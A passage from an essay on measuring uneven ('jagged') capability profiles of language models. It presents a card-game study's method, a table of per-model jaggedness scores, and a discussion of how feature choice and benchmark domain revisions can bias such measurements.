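- the number of different situations a player can face
- how much the best move depends on unseen cards and later play
- how much it depends on who the opponent is
- how much a player gains from taking its own cards into account
- how costly it is to choose a slightly worse move

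A model's strength may change gradually along these features, for example by falling as games get more complicated. It may also jump between games with similar features. Shadarevian and colleagues call the second kind of variation local jaggedness and calculate it in four steps.

They first estimate each model's strength in each game, in chips won relative to the average of the 12 models. They subtract the model's own average strength and divide by the typical size of random winnings in that game, so that high stakes don't count as jaggedness. Next, they fit a smooth surface that predicts a model's strength in each game from its results in the other 49, giving more weight to games with similar features. Finally, they take the differences r between actual and predicted strength and subtract the sampling noise:

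local jaggedness = √max[ 0, Var(r) − mean(SE²) ]

where SE is the standard error of the model's strength in a single game. A model whose strength follows the surface perfectly scores 0, even if it is far better at some games than others. The table gives results for seven of the 12 models, together with the share of each model's variation that the surface predicts.

| Model | Local jaggedness | 95% interval | Share predicted by the surface |
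|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.42 | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.21 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.08 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.08 | 1% |

Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest player, is clearly the most jagged. Among the nine models tested in spring 2026, it ranked first and Qwen 3.5 second in each random half of the data. The order of the rest is uncertain. Shadarevian and colleagues say they can't distinguish scores that differ by less than about 0.1, so the scores of 0.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.11 for the later GPT-6 Astra don't show whether OpenAI's models have become less jagged.

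Tests on artificial data give more reason for caution. When Shadarevian and colleagues simulated a model with real jumps of size 0.20, the method recovered 0.20. But it gave 0.11 for a model with no jumps, whose strength followed a curve along one of the features. Most of the values in the table could come from such a curve.

The measure also depends on the other players. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall but did worse than average in a simple three-card game. It had worked out the theoretically correct strategy, which includes some bluffing, but Llama 3.3 70B called every bluff and won six chips each time. Strength is also relative to the 12 models, so the measure can't show whether they all play a game well or all play it badly.

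### Whether choosing features brings the problem back

The features have an important advantage over named domains because Shadarevian and colleagues calculated them from simulated play, without using any language model's results. A model's loss at a game therefore could not have led the researchers to class that game as "hard".

Shadarevian and colleagues still had to decide which features to measure. They began with six preliminary features, used them to select the 50 games, and later replaced them with the five final ones. This choice affected at least one other result. With the final features, models that reasoned more about their own cards won significantly more in games where those cards mattered most (p = 0.002). The effect was smaller and not significant with the six preliminary features (p = 0.10). They report both results, so readers can judge the difference. The final features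 may simply be better, but the significant result would have been much less convincing if they had left out the other.

A feature missing from the list can also make a model look jagged. If a model does badly whenever a game includes an auction, and none of the five features reflects auctions, its strength will seem to jump between games that are similar on those features. A listed feature can stand in for something else. Games with more possible situations had longer rulebooks, and when Shadarevian and colleagues accounted for rulebook length, Llama's apparent weakness in such games shrank from 0.51 to 0.20 chips per standard deviation.

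The number of games also limits the method. Fifty games spread over five features allow only about two levels per feature, and Shadarevian and colleagues deliberately chose games that were far apart. Games counted as similar may therefore not be very similar, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump in scores from a smooth curve.

Another part of the study uses the models' scores to define a category. Shadarevian and colleagues combined the five features into a complexity score, with weights chosen to capture the differences between models. In the eight games with the highest complexity scores, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.6 chips, compared with 3.3 across all 50. Choosing the weights this way built in some widening, so they also learned the weights on half the games and applied them to the other half. The gap was then 5.2 chips, which suggests that most of the effect is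 real. But with equal weights for all five features it was only 3.85, so the result depends considerably on how one defines "complex".

Measured features reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, and they are available only where someone can calculate them. It is fairly clear how to count the situations in a card game, but much less clear which five numbers would put a poem and a question about a contract on the same scale.

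### When revising a domain is legitimate

One could object that these safeguards are too strict, because scientists often revise their categories as they learn more. Biologists, for example, stopped classifying whales as fish after studying them. Similarly, if testing shows that "reasoning" covers several unrelated skills, keeping it as one domain would be a mistake.

Looking at data before choosing an analysis isn't always harmful. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that the common rule against using data twice is too general. Bias arises when the information used to choose the analysis also affects the test result. For instance, an analyst who has seen only a model's overall score doesn't know which subjects it failed, so choosing domains at that point creates little bias.

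A revision made after seeing the scores is easiest to defend when the reason for it applies equally to strong and weak results. Gema and colleagues, for example, looked for faulty questions in every MMLU subject. If they had checked only the subjects where models did badly, they would have raised only low scores and made the models' abilities look more even than they are.

Evidence from many models is also a better reason to move a benchmark to another domain than one model's score. Desai and colleagues found across 53 models that the bias benchmark BBQ behaves more like a reasoning test, which is a reasonable argument for moving it. Anyone who moves it should recalculate the profiles of older models and publish the spread under both old and new definitions. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of a change between model generations comes from the move.

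The new definition should also yield a prediction that could fail. Suppose a critic says that competition mathematics no longer counts as reasoning because models have memorised its methods. The critic could define reasoning as solving problems that no known method fits, ask other people to write such problems in several subjects, including mathematics, and predict that a given model will fail to solve them. If it solves them, the critic should accept that it can reason in this sense and not change the definition again.
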